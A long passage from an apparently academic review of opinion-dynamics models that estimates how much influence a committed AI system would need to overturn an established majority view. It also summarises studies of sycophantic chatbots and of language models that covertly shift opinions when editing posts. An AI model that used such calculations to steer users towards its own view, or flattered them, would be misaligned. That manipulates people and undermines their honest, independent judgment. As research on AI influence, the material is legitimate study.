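| 0.01 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% |

With a 10 per cent advantage, the hub is more likely than not to overturn a unanimous population. An advantage also keeps a dissenter's chance of success from shrinking in proportion to 1/N as the population grows. In a large population, that chance then depends mainly on the size of the advantage (s), the dissenter's degree and how unequal the degrees are.

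The formula fails when the advantage s is large. In Di Vece and Corberi's simulations, it was within about 1 to 3 per cent of the results for small s but no longer fitted them once s reached about 1. At s = 3, nodes with the same number of contacts had different chances of winning. Nodes did worse if their contacts had many contacts of their own, presumably because those contacts had more people to copy and so picked the dissenter less often.

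The advantage s applies whenever someone who holds A picks any holder of B, so it belongs to the view rather than its source. An assistant that argues well for B in its own conversations has a high influence weight w, but it produces an advantage like those in the table only if its users then persuade their friends more easily than holders of A can.

### The weight one late source needs under the majority rule

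Under the majority rule, a hub's many contacts give its view no chance of spreading unless some of them are already close to switching. Consider a person who holds A and has d other contacts, a fraction x of whom also hold A. An assistant with influence weight w favours B. The signals for A add up to dx and those for B to d(1 − x) + w, so the person switches only if

w > d(2x − 1).

The right-hand side is A's lead among the person's contacts. For d = 25, x must be below 0.52 when w = 1 and below 0.66 when w = 8.

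Because contacts come in whole numbers, an assistant with a weight of w = 1 never converts an A-holder who has an odd number of other contacts. If 13 of a person's 25 other contacts hold A, the assistant only produces a tie, and the person keeps A. If 12 hold A, the person would have switched without the assistant. With w = 8, the assistant converts A-holders when between 13 and 16 of their 25 other contacts hold A.

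The required weight grows with both the number of contacts and the agreement among them:

| Share of contacts holding A | 10 contacts | 25 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | w above 2 | w above 5 | w above 20 |
| 80% | w above 6 | w above 15 | w above 60 |
| 100% | w above 10 | w above 25 | w above 100 |

Only the contacts whose views a person weighs on the question matter here. There may be three or four of them on a specialised topic and far more on a moral norm, so the assistant has its best chance on questions that people rarely discuss with anyone else.

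### Coalitions of hubs

Simulations on real networks seem to give hubs much more power than this. In *Majority vote and monopolies in social networks* (Avin, Mizrachi and colleagues, 2019), the best-connected people formed a coalition against everybody else, and their view won the majority vote and remained stable. In *Majority Vote in Social Networks* (Out and Zehmakan, 2021), a coalition of the 1 per cent of people with the most connections could decide the outcome when each member had an influence weight of about 8.

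Out and Zehmakan ran similar experiments on data from four online networks.

| Network | People | Links | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,138,499 | 2,990,443 | 5.25 |
| Slashdot, a technology news site | 82,168 | 582,533 | 14.18 |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 1,342,310 | 33.02 |
| Facebook, New Orleans | 63,731 | 817,090 | 25.64 |

At the start, the best-connected people held one view and everyone else held the other. Everyone then updated at the same time in each round, and a view won if more than half of the population held it at the end. On Facebook, a coalition of about 255 people, or 0.4 per cent of the population, won with a weight of 16.

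The data fit the model imperfectly. Out and Zehmakan treated one-way follows on Twitter and YouTube as two-way contacts, so a celebrity in the simulation listens to every follower. The Slashdot data include links between people who had marked each other as foes, which the model treats the same as links between friends.

Avin and colleagues found that a small coalition needed extremely large weights in preferential-attachment networks, which grow by the Barabási–Albert rule. Out and Zehmakan attribute the difference to clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another, which is high in real social networks and low in these artificial ones. They tested hyperbolic random graphs, artificial networks with both hubs and high clustering, and found that a coalition needed about the same size and weight as in the real networks.

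This comparison does not isolate clustering, because the hyperbolic networks also had larger hubs, with τ = 2.5 instead of 3. A short calculation suggests that hub size matters. In a Barabási–Albert network, the top 1 per cent hold about 10 per cent of all link ends. If a coalition member's contacts are otherwise random, a weight of 8 gives the coalition's view a signal of 8 × 0.10 = 0.80, against 0.90 for the other view, so members would tend to abandon their view in the first round. With τ = 2.5, the top 1 per cent hold about 22 per cent of link ends and the signals are about 1.7 against 0.8, so members would tend to reinforce one another's view. Clustering may still help, but larger hubs could account for part of the difference.

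Out and Zehmakan also tested two ways of resisting a coalition. One is for everybody to make new contacts at random, few of whom will belong to the coalition. On the Facebook network, with an influence weight of 16, this raised the share of the population the coalition needed from 0.4 to 10 per cent. But the experiment gave each person about 820 new contacts (twice the influence weight times the average degree), so it shows how dilution works but is hardly practical advice.

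The other is stubbornness, where people switch only when a large fraction of the weighted signals oppose their view. When that fraction was about 97 per cent, the coalition had to make up 33 per cent of the population. Many people may hold long-settled moral or political views roughly this way, which would make those views much harder to overturn than the basic experiments imply.

*Opinion formation at Ising social networks* (2025) examined a similar contest in which elite nodes never change their view and all other nodes start with random views, split evenly between the two sides. The elite's view prevails when the crowd's influence is weak, but the crowd's opinion dominates once that influence passes a critical level. Starting from an even split is much easier for the elite than starting against an established consensus.

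None of these coalitions is a good model of a single assistant. On Facebook, the coalition consisted of hundreds of people who agreed from the start, and one person could have several of them as contacts, each with a weight of 16. An assistant gives each user only one such source. But its users cannot outvote it, whereas a human hub with the same weight might switch. Several assistants that all favour B would resemble a coalition more closely if people treated them as separate sources.

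### Why the majority rule favours the view that is ahead

Without a heavily weighted source, even a tiny lead can decide the outcome. Tran and Vu (2019), in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks*, studied networks in which each pair of people is linked with probability 1/2 and everyone applies the majority rule once a day. They proved a result they call "the power of few". In any population of 550 or more, a side that starts with at least six people more than half of the population wins everyone over within four days with a probability of at least 93 per cent.

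In another simulation, 10,000 people started with 5,001 on one side and 4,999 on the other. The larger side won 94 per cent of 10,000 runs, usually by the third day. Under the copying rule, it would have won 50.01 per cent of the time.

Such a small lead can decide the outcome because it affects everyone at once. Each person has about 5,000 contacts, with on average one more from the larger side than from the smaller. Chance variation in who knows whom shifts this difference by around 50 in either direction, so each person is only slightly more likely to see a majority for the larger side. Across 10,000 people, however, this slight advantage turns a lead of 2 into a lead of about 160 after one day, give or take 100. The next update multiplies the lead by about 80 again, which is enough to convert nearly everyone. The smaller side wins mainly when chance reverses the lead on the first day.

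People have far fewer contacts than this, but the amplification also occurs in sparser networks. In *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs*, Goel and Sah (2026) showed that each update multiplies a small lead by roughly the square root of the average number of contacts. If a million people had 100 random contacts each and split 501,000 to 499,000, the lead of 2,000 would grow about tenfold a day. They also proved that a lead of this order, proportional to the square root of the population, almost certainly ends in unanimity when the population is large.

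Their proof requires the number of contacts to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the population, so it does not cover a network where people have, say, ten contacts however large the society is. In Out and Zehmakan's experiments on random networks of a million nodes, where opinions started evenly split, one view almost took over when nodes had 12 or more contacts on average. With eight or fewer, the population stayed close to an even split.

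The majority keeps its advantage in a network with hubs if the minority is scattered at random. *Local majority dynamics on preferential attachment graphs* (Abdullah, Bode and Fountoulakis, 2015) studies a model in which each person asks an odd number of random contacts and adopts their majority view. It proves that the majority almost certainly wins everyone over in a large preferential-attachment network if the minority is small enough. A minority below 23.2 per cent is small enough when people ask five contacts and each newcomer makes at least five links. When both numbers are 11, the limit is 42.1 per cent. A minority above these limits may still lose.

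Abdullah and colleagues contrast this with copying, where a minority gains an advantage by holding highly connected nodes. Their theorem assumes that the minority is placed at random, so it does not rule out a win for a late view that starts from the best-connected nodes.

Placement can reverse the result. *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2014) proves that in almost every network, a minority can catch up with or overtake the majority if its members are in the right positions and people update in the right order. The exceptions are networks with no links and those where nearly everyone is linked to everyone else. The general proof uses a minority of just under half the population, but much smaller groups can win in some specially designed networks. *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (Berger, 2001) proves that there are arbitrarily large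 networks in which a group of fixed size can convert everybody. Neither paper shows that such a reversal is likely in a real population.

Early speakers can also matter more than the number of people who privately hold a view. *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees* (Bahrani, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) models people who have private beliefs and announce their views one at a time, each following the majority of the announcements among their contacts. If everyone knows everyone, the whole population copies the first speaker, so when 60 per cent privately favour A and the rest favour B, B wins 40 per cent of the time. In preferential-attachment trees, where each newcomer makes only one link, the more common private view almost certainly ends with a majority. An assistant that answers before most people have said anything could be the first speaker, but a late one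 faces announcements that already favour A.

In all the theorems about small leads, the advantage goes to the view with more holders, whether or not it began first. An assistant therefore does not have to convert the whole population. It only has to bring B to the point where amplification starts to work in B's favour, and its influence weight moves that point. Suppose each person has 25 other contacts who resemble a random sample of the population, and the assistant always favours B with a weight of 8. Repeated application of the majority rule then gives these estimates:

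| Share of people who use the assistant | B overtakes A if A starts below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 71% |

An assistant with this weight could therefore overturn a moderate majority if nearly everyone used it, but only a very narrow one if a tenth of people did. It could not overturn a view held by 90 per cent of people in either case.

People who agree tend to know one another, so a person's contacts are not a random sample of the population. In Out and Zehmakan's experiments, a minority view that started well below half sometimes survived on real networks but disappeared on most of the artificial ones. When they added random links to the Slashdot network, the larger side took over there too. Close-knit groups can therefore keep holding A after an assistant has won over everyone else, or keep holding B while the rest of the population holds A.

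## Models with adoption thresholds and committed minorities

Under the majority rule, a person adopts B only once about half of their signals favor it. The threshold rule can require a much smaller fraction, and people who adopt B under it never return to A. B can then spread through much of the population in a cascade, with each adoption leading to others, even if it starts late and with few holders.

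### People whom a single contact can move

When B starts from one person, hardly anyone has two adopters among their contacts, so at first B can spread only through people who adopt after one contact has. Watts calls these people vulnerable. A person with k contacts is vulnerable if their threshold is at most 1/k. With a threshold of 0.2, anyone with five contacts or fewer is vulnerable.

Vulnerable people also have to be in contact with one another, or B stops after a step or two. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, write the condition as κ > 1, where

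κ = (1/z) × the sum over k of k(k − 1) × p_k × F(1/k).

Here z is the average number of contacts, p_k is the share of people with k contacts, and F(1/k) is the probability that a threshold is at most 1/k. The factor k appears because a link is more likely to lead to someone with many contacts. The factor k − 1 is the number of contacts to whom that person can pass B. κ is thus the average number of vulnerable people whom each newly converted one converts.

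If everyone has a threshold of 0.2 and links form at random, κ exceeds 1 only when people have between about 1 and 5.8 contacts on average. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that the network breaks into separate pieces below the lower limit, while above the upper limit most people have too many contacts who still hold the old view. For the upper limit, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that the threshold must be below one divided by the average number of contacts.

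This makes hubs hard to convert. With a threshold of 0.2, a person with 100 contacts needs 20 adopters among them before adopting B, but then exposes all 100 to it. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (McSweeney, 2015) describes the best-connected nodes as the most resistant, other things being equal. A cascade usually has to grow among less connected people before it can spread through the hubs.

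The upper limit is less strict in finite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes how two converted people sometimes share a contact whom neither could have converted alone. That contact adopts B and can carry it into another cluster of vulnerable people. An assistant could be the second source in such cases, so even a small influence weight can sometimes have a large effect.

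Differences between people's thresholds matter even more. If everyone has 20 contacts and a threshold of 0.2, nobody is vulnerable. If thresholds instead range evenly from 0 to 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but one person in eight has a threshold of 0.05 or less and adopts once a single contact has adopted. Each of these people has 19 other contacts, so κ is about 2.4 (19 × 1/8) and one adopter can set off a cascade.

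Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that the outcome in dense networks depends on how common very low thresholds are. Suppose the share of people with thresholds below x scales as x^α for small x. If α is below 1, adding contacts makes cascades easier, because each adopter reaches enough extra people to outweigh the lower chance that each one adopts. If α is above 1, adding contacts eventually prevents cascades from a single adopter. When low thresholds are rarer still, the decline in cascades depends on how quickly people with few contacts disappear as the network becomes denser.

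The paper assumes that a person's threshold doesn't depend on how many contacts they have. The condition changes if well-connected people are more or less cautious than others. It also establishes only that a cascade is possible, without giving its probability or final size.

### Does it help to start with well-connected people?

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the popular idea that a few influential people drive changes in opinion. They defined influentials as the tenth of the population who influence the most others on a given issue, and compared the average cascade started by an influential with the average started by an ordinary person.

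Under most of the conditions they simulated, influentials were only modestly more important than average people. The size of a cascade depended mainly on whether a critical mass of easily influenced people influenced one another. Once B had spread through that group, the rest of the population followed. Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reports that influentials' ideas spread much further in a few of the networks, but that those networks were unlikely to resemble the real world.

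In the basic model, influentials rarely have many times the influence of other people. Watts and Dodds also exclude public figures such as Oprah Winfrey, because they treat influence through the media as a separate question. An assistant with millions of users is closer to a broadcaster than to their influentials, so their result does not show that its influence would be weak. The result still implies that an assistant will have little effect, despite its reach, if few people are easy to influence.

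Hubs help more when many of them adopt B at the start. In *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks*, Snyder, Cai and D'Souza (2020) simulated 25,000 people in two communities, with an average of 20 contacts each and an adoption threshold of 0.4. They placed all the initial adopters in one community, either at random or in its best-connected positions. Fewer initial adopters were needed to convert the whole network when they held the best-connected positions, especially when some people had far more contacts than others.

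But neither method worked unless at least 20 to 26 per cent of links, depending on the distribution of degrees, ran between the two communities. With fewer links between them, B could not take over the second community even if everyone in the first held it. When 20 per cent of links run between the communities, someone with 20 contacts has about four in the other community, but adopts B only if more than eight contacts hold it. An assistant with users in both communities avoids this barrier because it can support B in each directly. Each community still needs enough adopters of its own, unless the assistant's weight alone is enough.

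### Why people may need several sources

Whether these thresholds are realistic depends on what is spreading. Centola's *Complex contagions* gives four reasons why people may adopt something only after several of their contacts have. It may be useful only if others use it too, as with a social network. People may also fear disapproval, doubt that it is worth adopting, or need the excitement of a group, as when joining a protest.

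An assistant could help with doubts about cost or credibility, but it can do much less about the other reasons, because those depend on what a person's friends and colleagues do. For example, someone may still follow a moral norm in public after an assistant has persuaded them that it is mistaken.

Centola cites State and Adamic's analysis of Facebook, where nearly three million users changed their profile picture to an equals sign within a week in 2013 to support same-sex marriage. Popular photos typically spread after a single contact had shared them, but most people changed their profile picture only after seeing several others do so. Contacts who had not changed theirs suggested that the cause was not yet widely accepted.

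Centola argues that highly connected people often hold back a change until it has spread among people with fewer contacts, because they see more signals against it. Centola also found that when a behaviour needs reinforcement to spread, scale-free networks are much less robust at spreading it than networks where people have more equal numbers of contacts.

In theories of complex contagion, behaviors often spread better through tight groups of friends than through long-distance links, because a long link usually provides only one source of influence. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) show in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that the reverse can be true if some people adopt before they reach their threshold. They modeled people in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, then replaced half of the links with random ones. Adoption normally required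 two adopting contacts, but one was enough with a small probability q.

B would stall in the rewired network without these early adoptions. It first spreads slowly along the ring through people who need only one contact. Once a long enough stretch of the ring has adopted B, some distant person has random links to two people in it, and B starts spreading there too. In a population 100 times larger, the spread takes 100 times as long on the original ring but only about ten times as long with random links.

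This proof applies to a population of a million only if q is well above 0.1 per cent. That condition is easy to meet, and Eckles and colleagues cite field studies in which many people adopted after only one contact had. The result also requires that people seldom abandon B after adopting it. An assistant could produce such early adoptions throughout a population, but they will accumulate only if users keep B when their friends disagree.

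### A contact that everyone shares

Suppose everyone has 20 randomly chosen human contacts and a threshold of 0.2, so that a person needs four adopters. Everyone also consults an assistant that always favours B with weight w. The signals now add up to 20 + w, of which B needs a fifth, and the assistant supplies w of them. The number of human adopters needed is therefore

0.2 × (20 + w) − w = 4 − 0.8w, rounded up.

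An assistant with a weight of 2 lowers the number from four to three. One with a weight of 1 leaves it at four, because 3.2 rounds up.

We can estimate the effect on the whole population by tracking the chance that a random contact has adopted B, as Snyder and colleagues do. The last column gives the share of people, chosen at random, who must hold B at the start for it to spread to nearly everyone.

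| Assistant's weight | Human adopters a person needs | Starting share B needs |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, or w = 1 | 4 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 1 | One person |
| 5 | 0 | None |

An assistant of weight 2 changes the outcome only when between 1.4 and 3.7 per cent of people hold B at the start. If 2 per cent hold it, B stalls at about 2.1 per cent without the assistant and reaches nearly everyone with it. If 1 per cent hold it, B stalls in both cases, and if 5 per cent do, B succeeds even without the assistant. The lower end of this range rises to 2.0 per cent if half of the population uses the assistant, and to 3.2 per cent if a tenth does.

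The same assistant makes less difference when thresholds are higher. With a threshold of 0.5, it reduces the number of human adopters needed from ten to nine and the required starting share from about 29 to 24 per cent. Few late views on settled moral questions start with that much support.

However, the assistant can start a cascade alone if some people have few enough contacts. With a threshold of 0.2 and a weight of 2, it converts everyone who has eight contacts or fewer. If the number of contacts varies randomly around an average of 20, about 0.2 per cent of people are in this group and B stalls at about 0.3 per cent. If the average is 15, the group makes up about 4 per cent. Another third of the population has between 9 and 13 contacts and needs only one human adopter among them, so B spreads to nearly everyone.

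Such sensitivity makes a real cascade hard to predict, even when a survey shows how many people hold B.

### Sources that never give up their view

The assistant in this example is a committed agent, because it favours B whatever its users think. Under the copying rule, if the assistant never switches, B is certain to win in a finite population with no committed supporters of A. In the earlier example, where everyone had eight human contacts and an assistant of weight 1, B won with a probability of only 1/10 because the assistant also copied its users.

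The assistant also wins quickly. At each update, a person copies the assistant with probability 1/9, while copying between people leaves A's share unchanged on average, so A's expected share halves about every six updates per person. A human hub may have just as many contacts but can go back to A before its influence has spread.

Under the copying rule, a single committed agent ensures eventual consensus in any finite population, as Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking co-existence*. In a large population where anyone can copy anyone, a fixed fraction of committed agents also draws everyone else to its opinion. If 1 per cent of people are committed to B, A's share halves about every 69 updates per person.

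Established views usually have committed supporters too. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) calculates what happens when both sides have them. Each view's average share of the population settles at its share of the committed agents, so 162 agents committed to B and 18 committed to A would give B an average of 90 per cent. The size of the fluctuations depends on the number of committed agents and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 16 committed agents on each side, B's share usually stays within about nine percentage points of one half, even among millions of people.

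By the same reasoning, if 10 per cent of people in the assistant example were committed to A, support for B would settle at about half the population. A second assistant of equal weight that always favoured A would have a similar effect. Under the copying rule, B is therefore certain to win only if it faces no committed opposition, which is unlikely for a political or moral view.

Even without committed opponents, B may fail to reach consensus if small groups have more influence than their size suggests. Kitching and colleagues model a group's influence as proportional to its size raised to the power q. With q = 0.5, a remaining 1 per cent of A-holders has as much influence as 10 per cent would under plain copying. This advantage grows as A becomes rarer, so no number of committed agents can eliminate A in a very large population. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments with people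 have found influence that grows less than in proportion to group size.

### When a critical mass is necessary

Under some other rules, committed agents have little effect until their number passes a threshold. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) lists the majority rule and the naming game among these. In the naming game, a person can hold view A, view B or both. A speaker mentions one of the views they hold, and a listener who does not hold it adds it. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other view.

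When a committed agent mentions B to someone who holds A, that person then holds both views. If nearly everyone else holds A, the next speaker will probably mention A, which makes the person drop B. B makes lasting progress only if people often hear it a second time before they hear A.

*Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (Thompson, Szymanski and Lim, 2014) reports that if everyone can talk to everyone else, committed agents must make up about 9.8 per cent of the population to tip the consensus. Above that level, the time to consensus grows as the logarithm of the population size, while below it the time grows exponentially, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. In a population of millions, a committed minority of 5 per cent would in practice never win.

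An assistant can talk to everyone, so to match a committed minority of 10 per cent of the population, it would need to supply roughly a tenth of what people hear on the subject. For someone with 20 human contacts, it would need the weight of just over two of them. But in the naming game, a repeated answer from the same assistant counts as much as an answer from a new person. If people discount repetition, the assistant would need to be considerably more persuasive.

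The figure of 10 per cent is specific to this game. Cardillo and Masuda studied a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice as others. In one set of simulations, the outcome changed abruptly when committed agents reached about 15 per cent of the population. In related calculations, the critical level ranged from 8 to 40 per cent depending on how strongly agents responded to differences in payoff, and there was no critical mass when that response was very strong. An experiment with people has also found a critical mass in a version of the naming game.

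Placing committed agents at hubs makes a large difference under copying and little under the majority rule. *On the impact of zealots in a population of susceptible agents* (Njougouo, Reina and colleagues, 2024) simulated a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 people, each with at least eight contacts. The committed agents supported a slightly inferior option, which people communicated 90 per cent as strongly as the other. Under copying, 16 committed agents at hubs won over the population, but more than 100 were needed when each had only eight contacts.

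This may be because the 16 largest hubs have more links in total than 100 people with eight contacts each. Under the growth formula for these networks, the hubs have about 10 per cent of all link ends and the 100 people have 5 per cent.

Under the majority rule, even 128 committed agents with eight contacts each converted nobody, and placing committed agents at hubs changed the result only in very unequal networks. The simulations started with opinion evenly divided, so they probably overstate what 16 committed hubs could do for a view that starts late.

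### When people can hold both views

In most of these models, adopting B means giving up A. Min and San Miguel (2018), in *Competition and dual users in complex contagion processes*, studied what happens when people can use both an established product (A) and a late rival (B). They simulated 100,000 people with four contacts on average. In one set of runs, 60 per cent already used A, 1 per cent started with B, and the rest used neither.

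In the exclusive version, someone who uses A switches only if at least 16 per cent of their contacts use B and fewer than 20 per cent use A. A person with four contacts could switch only if none of them used A alone, since one contact is 25 per cent of the total. B spread among people who had used neither product, but A survived alongside it.

In the compatible version, a person with one B-using contact out of four starts using both A and B. Others count this person as a user of B when deciding whether to adopt it, and the person drops A once few enough contacts use only A. With these settings, B replaced A almost completely. Under some other settings, B hardly spread in the exclusive version but still took over in the compatible one.

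Dual use does not always enable a latecomer to succeed. B failed in both versions when A had too many users at the start or when B's threshold was above 25 per cent. It also failed when people had more than about ten contacts on average, because the few initial users of B then made up too small a share of anyone's contacts.

The model also makes A easier to displace, because people who use both products count in favour of adopting B but no longer count in favour of keeping A. In reality, a friend who uses two messaging services is still reachable on the old one, which is a reason to keep it.

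Some opinions fit the compatible version better than others. Someone who believes that high energy prices caused inflation can later accept that government spending also contributed. An assistant can offer the second explanation without refuting the first, and the person may give the second more weight over time. Two interpretations of a novel or two approaches to raising children can also coexist.

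Holding two views at once is harder when they answer the same yes-or-no question. A person cannot consistently believe that abortion is always wrong and that it is sometimes permissible. But many people can see merit in both sides or stay undecided for years, and this ambivalence could serve as an intermediate stage. When a vote or a public declaration forces a choice, the exclusive version is probably closer to what happens.

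The outcome also depends on which view people voice while they hold both. Thompson and colleagues consider people who prefer to voice the view they think is more widely accepted. If they voice A 60 per cent of the time, the balance point of the naming game moves from one third of people holding each view alone to 21 per cent holding only A and 47 per cent holding only B, so B needs far more support to win. If people who hold both views are also reluctant to drop either, neither view may win. In the version where only listeners change their views, this happens once people who hold both refuse to choose more than half of the time, and most of the population ends up holding both.

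## Models and simulations that include an AI system

Researchers have begun to include AI systems in models of opinion dynamics. Some add a source that everyone consults, some add a filter on what people write to one another, and some replace the people with language models. The AI is usually present from the start. Two papers include a late start. In one, well-connected people change sides late, and in the other, committed agents join a group of language models that already agrees. Neither includes a widely used assistant that arrives late with its own view, but the equations often show what effect one would have.

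### How an assistant differs from a hub

An assistant answers only when someone asks, which breaks the assumption that a source reaches all its contacts in one step. This puts a view that starts late at a disadvantage. In the earlier population of 10,000, where 60 per cent of people used an assistant that started two steps late, B ended up with about 90 per cent. If only a tenth of those users asked about the subject in each step, B's share would fall to about 45 per cent.

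The assistant also answers in private. Threshold models assume that people can see which of their contacts have adopted a view, but nobody sees a friend's conversation with an assistant. If half of the people the assistant persuades keep quiet, someone who needs to see four adopters among 20 contacts will switch only once eight have adopted. This silence weakens B most where people fear disapproval. But a private answer may have a higher influence weight than the same claim made in company, because no friend is there to object.

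A node in the older models holds one view at a time, whereas an assistant's answer varies with the user and the wording of the question. If an assistant with weight w favours B in a fraction p of its answers and A in the rest, its average push towards B is w(2p − 1). With w = 8 and p = 0.75, the push is 4, half that of an assistant that always favoured B. Tailoring the arguments to each user could raise w and offset some of this loss.

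Assistants also tend to echo the user, which researchers call sycophancy, so unlike a committed agent's view, their answers depend on who is listening. Suppose an assistant repeats the user's view with probability s and otherwise favours B. It pushes people who hold A towards B only if s is below one half. Above that, it protects the established view, because most users hold A when B starts late. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed in a formal model that such a chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. Telling users about the sycophancy reduced the risk without removing it.

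Models of committed agents assume a fixed view, but developers train assistants on what people write, so an assistant's answers may drift towards the view most people have expressed. When B starts late, that view is usually A. If B later takes the lead, retraining would begin to help B.

### An AI that averages people's opinions

Several models study this last difference alone, with an AI that has no view of its own. One of them builds on the Hegselmann–Krause model, where an opinion is a number between 0 and 1 and people listen only to those whose opinions are close to theirs. We can put A at 0 and B at 1. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI "oracle" whose opinion O is the average of everyone's opinion one step earlier. Person i then updates by the rule

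x_i(t+1) = β × O(t) + (1 − β) × (average of all opinions within ε of x_i(t)),

where β is the weight people give the oracle and ε is the largest difference they tolerate.

Rodrigo simulated 500 people whose initial opinions were spread evenly over the scale. When everyone gave the oracle some weight, all opinions converged on one value, even if that weight was only 1 per cent. When people listened to the oracle only if its opinion was within ε of their own, separate camps usually survived. If the weight was low and ε was large, the oracle sometimes drew the camps together slowly enough for them to merge.

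The oracle was present from the start, but the same rule applies to one that arrives after the population has split. Suppose 80 per cent of people are at 0 and 20 per cent at 1, too far apart to listen to each other. If everyone listens to the oracle, the gap between the camps shrinks by a fraction β at each step. With β = 0.01, the gap halves about every 69 steps, and both camps end up at 0.2, much closer to where the larger camp started.

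If we instead fix O at 1, so that the assistant always favours B, everyone who gives it any weight eventually moves to B, however late it starts. This does not happen when people listen only to opinions near their own, because with ε = 0.08 an assistant at 1 has no direct influence on anyone below 0.92.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, let some people's opinions count for more than others' in the AI's training data. Their starting point is the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly takes a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. The AI's output a and the opinions p_i then change as follows:

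a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × (average opinion, weighted by presence in the training data)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) × (average opinion of i's contacts) + β_i × a(t).

A high ρ means slow retraining, and β_i is person i's reliance on the AI. Under mild conditions everyone ends up with the same opinion, for which Acemoglu and colleagues derive a formula. In the simplest case, where everybody listens equally to everybody else and relies on the AI to the same degree β, it reduces to

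(β × D + (1 − ρ) × P) / (β + 1 − ρ).

Here P is the population's average starting opinion and D is the same average weighted by presence in the training data. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, P and D count equally. If 10 per cent of people start at B but write 30 per cent of the training data, the population settles at 0.2 instead of 0.1. If they write only 10 per cent of it, the AI changes nothing. It also changes nothing if it arrives after everyone has agreed on A, because it then has only A to learn from. An assistant of this kind can help a view that starts late only if the view's supporters write more than their share of the training data.

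Acemoglu and colleagues mainly studied whether the AI brings people closer to the truth. They found that when retraining exceeds a critical speed, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of segregation and AI use they considered. Over-representing the majority is also harmful. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and accounts for more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the AI makes learning worse, and the damage increases with segregation.

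A platform's predictions can also reduce disagreement without anyone intending it. *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) describes a model in which predictions influence people's opinions, people then influence one another, and the resulting opinions become data for the next predictions. A prediction for one person draws on data from strangers, so it links people who have never met. Consensus can then emerge in networks where peer influence alone would leave lasting disagreement, even if every prediction is accurate. But the predictions follow existing opinions, so they don't independently promote a view that is introduced late.

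Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors feed on themselves. They track the average error in society, e, and the error in the AI's output, q:

e(t+1) = m × e(t) + b × q(t)

q(t+1) = γ × q(t) + (1 − γ) × e(t).

In the first line, m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). Here μ is the fraction of people's information that comes from AI, α is the factor by which conversation multiplies errors, δ is the fraction of errors that checking removes, and κ is the fraction of the AI's error that filters remove before it reaches anyone. The second line describes retraining, where γ is the share of older data. Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

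With α = 1.2, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and no filtering, the sum is 1.026, so even small errors grow. Filtering out a tenth of the AI's error is just enough to stop this. Raising μ to 0.5 also stops it, because the sum falls to 0.99. The sum falls because α multiplies the errors people pass to one another but not those they take directly from the AI, so more reliance on AI can limit the growth of errors in a network that amplifies them.

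Because these equations are linear, an error that enters late grows at the same rate as an early one. However, the error does not have to displace a competing view, so the model cannot be used to determine whether a late view would replace an established one.

### An AI that edits what people write

An assistant can also influence people who never consult it, if their friends use it to write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve human-written posts, or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, then used text classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

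Even among edits that stayed on the author's side, the models shifted the strength of opinion in a consistent direction on most topics. For example, they moved posts towards support for gun control and against atheism. The opinions models gave when asked directly only moderately predicted how they would edit (a correlation of 0.41). They gave favourable answers about atheism, even though their edits moved posts against it.

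To see what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never quite let go of their original opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × (weighted average of f(x_j(t)) over i's contacts j).

Here λ measures stubbornness, which can differ between people, and f turns the opinion someone holds into the opinion others read. In the simplest version, f(x) = (1 − c)x + cν, so the AI pulls every post a fraction c of the way towards its neutral point ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν. For a person with 20 equally weighted contacts and c = 0.1, that neighbour has about 2.2 times as much influence as each contact.

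The edits compound as people respond to one another's edited posts. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the population's average opinion shifts by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)c) × c(ν − average original opinion).

The part after the multiplication sign is the effect of editing everyone's original opinion once. If the original average is 0.4, the neutral point is 0.8 and c = 0.1, one round of edits adds 0.04. With λ = 0.3 the final average is 0.48, still below the midpoint. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.59. The AI therefore moves the average across the midpoint only if people are fairly easy to influence.

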